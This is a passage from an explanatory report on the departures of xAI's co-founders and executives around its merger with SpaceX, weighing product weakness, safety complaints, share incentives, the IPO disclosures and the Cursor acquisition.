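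The reshuffle followed engineering and reliability problems at xAI's sites in Tennessee and Mississippi. After a rushed build, the facilities ran for months without backup power or backup cooling, according to people familiar with the work. Without these backups, a single power or cooling failure can shut down the machines and interrupt training. SpaceX also delayed the start of construction on data centers outside Memphis, including in Texas.

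This gives the data-center changes a clearer practical cause than most of the other exits have. It doesn't show whether Palmer was to blame or whether he resigned. xAI had built Colossus in a hurry in 2024, so the pace was probably not his choice alone.

Michael Truell of Cursor, who came from outside Musk's companies, became chief product officer after SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026.

### Tenures and destinations

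The dates below are for the post shown, though Lim had worked at xAI for most of a year before her promotion. Yaccarino's tenure includes almost two years before xAI bought X.

| Name | Post | Tenure | Stated reason | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive, X | May 2023 to July 2025, about 26 months | None | eMed |
| Robert Keele | General counsel | May 2024 to August 2025, about 15 months | More time with his children; he also mentioned a difference in worldview with Musk | Skydio |
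| Mike Liberatore | Chief financial officer | April to July 2025, 102 days | None | OpenAI |
| Lily Lim | Head of legal affairs | August to late 2025, a few months | None known | Not known |
| Anthony Armstrong | Chief financial officer, xAI and X | October 2025 to April 2026, six months | None known | Not known |
| Haofei Wang | Head of product engineering, X | Left by September 2025 | None known | Not known |
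| Patrick Traughber | Head of consumer products and payments, X | Left by September 2025 | None known | Not known |
| Uday Ruddarraju | Head of infrastructure engineering, X and xAI | Left by September 2025 | None known | OpenAI |
| Dave Heinzinger | Communications executive, X | Three months | None known | Former employer |
| John Stoll | Communications executive, X | Nine months | None known | Former employer |
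| Jake Palmer | Head of physical infrastructure | Left in late July 2026 | None known | Not known |

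## What explains the departures and where the company went next

Musk said the departures came from reorganising a growing company. Former employees blamed weak products and neglect of safety, and the rising value of xAI's shares made it easier to leave. The evidence is strongest for weak products, partly because Musk eventually admitted the problem. No single explanation covers all eleven co-founders. Yang left because he was ill, for example, and too little is known about Nordeen's exit to say what caused it.

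### Musk's account

Musk set out his plan at a staff meeting in the week that Wu and Ba resigned. Bloomberg Law dates the meeting to 11 February, though other reports put it a day earlier. The four new teams would work on Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees. He also said that some people suit the early stages of a venture better than the later ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Field's article in The Verge, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quotes his public statement that the reorganisation "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

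Musk probably dismissed some of the staff who left that month, but he didn't say which ones. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counted at least six researchers, besides Wu and Ba, who had announced their exits in the previous few weeks. Three days later, Ha's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (2026) reported at least 11 engineers and two co-founders leaving that week. Some of them said they were leaving to start something new.

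Musk's explanation fits the co-founders less well. In the reorganisation, he gave Pohlen, Zhang and Kroiss new posts, and all three left within seven weeks. If Musk was removing people who suited only a startup's first years, he is unlikely to have put three of them in charge of important work. He may have changed his mind about them, but that would mean his February plan failed within weeks.

In mid-March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as he had once done at Tesla. He and a colleague were also reviewing rejected job applications, and he apologised to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned away. The review makes xAI look more like a company short of good staff than one shedding people it had outgrown. In May, xAI laid off about ten people and restructured the Grok team again.

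### Weak products

Musk's criticism in March was mostly about coding. The Next Web reports that he said xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software on a user's instructions. The admission is good evidence because it went against his interests. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI in January, at a valuation of about $230 billion, and Tesla shareholders were suing Musk, arguing that he had steered their company's money into his own private venture. His statement that xAI needed rebuilding gave them a new argument.

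A former employee described much the same problem to The Verge, saying that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes him as saying that the company worked fast but never made a "step function change", or sudden jump ahead, over what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. The reported tensions before Ba's exit also concerned the models' performance, and Nicolls made the same complaint in his April memo. A chief executive, a critical former employee and a newly appointed president have different reasons to speak, so their agreement makes this account somewhat more credible.

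It is harder to say how the weak products led to resignations. Musk may have lost patience with the people in charge, or they may have lost faith in the company. Zhang's move away from coding a month before he left fits the first possibility. The Next Web favours the second, arguing that researchers had little reason to stay for a rebuild once Musk had admitted that the product had failed. But nine of the eleven had left by the end of the week of that admission, so it could have influenced only Kroiss and Nordeen.

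The Next Web also blames Musk's management style, arguing that his speed and appetite for risk work well in hardware engineering but badly in research, where the best people can easily find other work and don't tolerate instability. SpaceX has kept its finance chief since 2011, which gives some support to the claim about hardware. The evidence for the claim about research comes mostly from xAI. The Next Web's other main example is Twitter, which lost about 80% of its staff within months of Musk's purchase, but Twitter was not a research laboratory and Musk laid off much of its workforce himself.

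### Neglect of safety

Field's article, published on 13 February, based its account of safety at xAI on two former employees. One, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said many people at the company had become disillusioned with its sexual content and its disregard for safety. Futurism quotes one source as calling safety a "dead org" at xAI and saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", but The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* attributes the second remark to the other source. It adds that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

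Public evidence supports part of this. According to Ha, users had made more than a million sexualised images with Grok. Before listing its shares, SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Grok offered a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. SpaceX presented them as a way to give users more control, but acknowledged that they carried a higher risk of explicit images made without consent. The lighter restrictions were therefore at least partly a deliberate product choice.

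The accounts give much less information about why the co-founders left. Neither source is known to be a co-founder, and Ha notes that at least one had left before the February wave. None of the eleven publicly gave xAI's safety record as a reason for leaving. Babuschkin came closest when he said he would fund safety research, but he made no complaint about the company.

A lawsuit complicates the safety explanation. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued xAI and SpaceX in California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's listing. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he was promoted to a leadership post within months and repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". He says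 Ba, his supervisor, fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. He is seeking unspecified damages from the companies for alleged retaliation and wrongful discharge.

Kim blames Ba rather than Musk, saying that Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. This contradicts the accounts given to The Verge, in which Musk resisted safeguards. It also makes Ba's exit harder to read as a protest over safety, because Ba ran safety and, if Kim is right, was blocking it. Both versions could be partly true if Musk asked for testing in principle but pressed for a less restricted chatbot.

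xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. As of June no court had tested the claims, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), and it is unclear how the case has progressed since. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director xAI had listed as an adviser when it launched. His job gives him a professional interest in the subject, though he had presumably cared about it before he was hired.

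### Money and opportunity

xAI's valuation roughly tripled between March 2025 and the SpaceX merger. SpaceX paid in its own shares and took over xAI's employee share plans, so the co-founders' holdings became a stake in a company preparing to go public. The size of those holdings is not public. Zhang reportedly had $100 million of his own to put into Epochal, which gives some idea of what one co-founder could afford.

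The merger may have made leaving easier, but it also gave people a reason to wait. SpaceX shares did not trade publicly until June, more than two months after the last co-founder left, and employees who leave normally lose the shares they have not yet earned. Between the end of March and 11 May, SpaceX employees forfeited about 10 million restricted stock units (promises of future shares), which would have been worth about $1.4 billion at the offering price of $135. That figure covers all of SpaceX and starts after the last co-founder had left, so it shows only that leaving could be expensive. Someone interested purely in money would have left in February only if most of their shares were already secure.

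Higher pay at rivals is a weaker explanation for the co-founders' departures. The Next Web reports that Meta had offered leading researchers as much as $300 million over four years, but Kosic is the only co-founder known to have gone straight to one of xAI's large competitors, and he did so in 2024. Four others now run or help run their own startups. Competitors' offers probably mattered more to staff below the co-founders, since OpenAI hired xAI's finance chief and two of its infrastructure engineers.

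### Other laboratories

Founders often leave AI laboratories, so some of this turnover is ordinary. OpenAI announced eleven founders in December 2015, including Musk and Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive. Three years later, about half had left, including Musk. By contrast, all seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 were still there in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and it lost at least three co-founders within a year. It is too new for a three-year comparison, but it lost co-founders faster in its early months than xAI did.

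At the start of 2026, nearly three years after its founding, xAI still had eight of its eleven co-founders, a better record than OpenAI's at about the same age. All eight had left by the end of March. Their departures were unusual because they happened so quickly and because no co-founder stayed. OpenAI lost founders in its early years but kept several of its central researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who could carry its work forward.

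### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX published its listing document, the S-1, in May 2026. The company described Musk as the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success", as quoted in Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). But it had no key-person insurance on him, which pays a company if it loses someone it depends on.

SpaceX was much less specific about xAI's losses. In the June amendment, it said that a tight labour market had already made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for AI. It warned that "continued turnover" could hurt morale and create other difficulties as it expanded the AI business. It also listed the loss of key personnel among the risks of integrating companies it had bought. By writing "continued", SpaceX acknowledged that people had been leaving, but it did not say in these warnings that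 the entire founding team had gone.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 16 June about omissions from SpaceX's IPO filing. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group said that SpaceX had left out both the co-founders' exits and Musk's statement about rebuilding xAI. It argued that these should have prompted SpaceX to consider an impairment test, which checks whether assets have lost so much value that a company must write them down. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised investors to be cautious about buying them. The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

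SOC has a stronger case on disclosure than on accounting. Musk's March statement was public, but investors would reasonably expect to find something so important in the prospectus. The argument for a write-down is less clear because Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX therefore treated the merger as a deal under common control. Under US rules, the buyer in such a deal normally keeps the acquired company's existing book values, so the $250 billion price would not itself have created an asset of that size to write down. Older assets, such as those from Musk's purchase of Twitter, could still have needed an impairment test.

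### Coding, computing power and Grok

By mid-March, xAI had hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from the coding company Cursor. The hires are fairly directly connected to the departures, because Zhang had just left and Kroiss, his successor in coding, was about to leave. Musk also had a reason to hire in this area unrelated to either man, since he had just said the product was uncompetitive.

On 21 April, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. On 16 June, four days after its listing, SpaceX chose to buy, and it completed the all-stock purchase on 14 August. The price was about twice Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation from the previous November. It was also nearly eight times the entire 2025 market for AI coding tools, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at $7.65 billion.

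xAI's weakness in coding came before the departures and would have given SpaceX a motive to buy Cursor even if everyone had stayed. Still, Kroiss left less than a month before the April agreement, and by then xAI had lost both co-founders who had led its coding work. Their exits probably made an outside team more attractive. The purchase caused a problem in August, when OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor because Musk's companies had broken contracts. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December.

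xAI also became a supplier of computing power to its competitors. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for it. One month of those payments is more than the AI business, including X, brought in during the whole first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $818 million according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Google also rents capacity at Colossus. Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the two products that Musk had said xAI's tools could not match, so xAI now earns money from a company it is trying to catch.

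The rentals followed the departures, but there is little reason to think the departures caused them. A smaller research team might have left machines idle, though xAI had also been building very quickly. The power its AI data centers could draw rose from 0.3 gigawatts in March 2025 to one gigawatt a year later. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI business accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending and lost $2.5 billion from operations, a loss that was reason enough to look for paying customers.

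Musk's plans for computing power in space also predate most of the exits. He said that SpaceX had bought xAI to build data centers in orbit, where he expects AI computing to be cheapest. He now holds about 302 million restricted shares, worth roughly $41 billion at the offering price, that vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. SpaceX told investors that nobody had yet operated this kind of AI computing in orbit.

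Grok has yet to catch up. On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. Losing the people who had led pretraining, reasoning and coding probably didn't help, but xAI was already behind when they worked there. Their departure may have widened the gap, or the new staff and the Cursor purchase may have narrowed it, but Musk's remark isn't enough to tell which.
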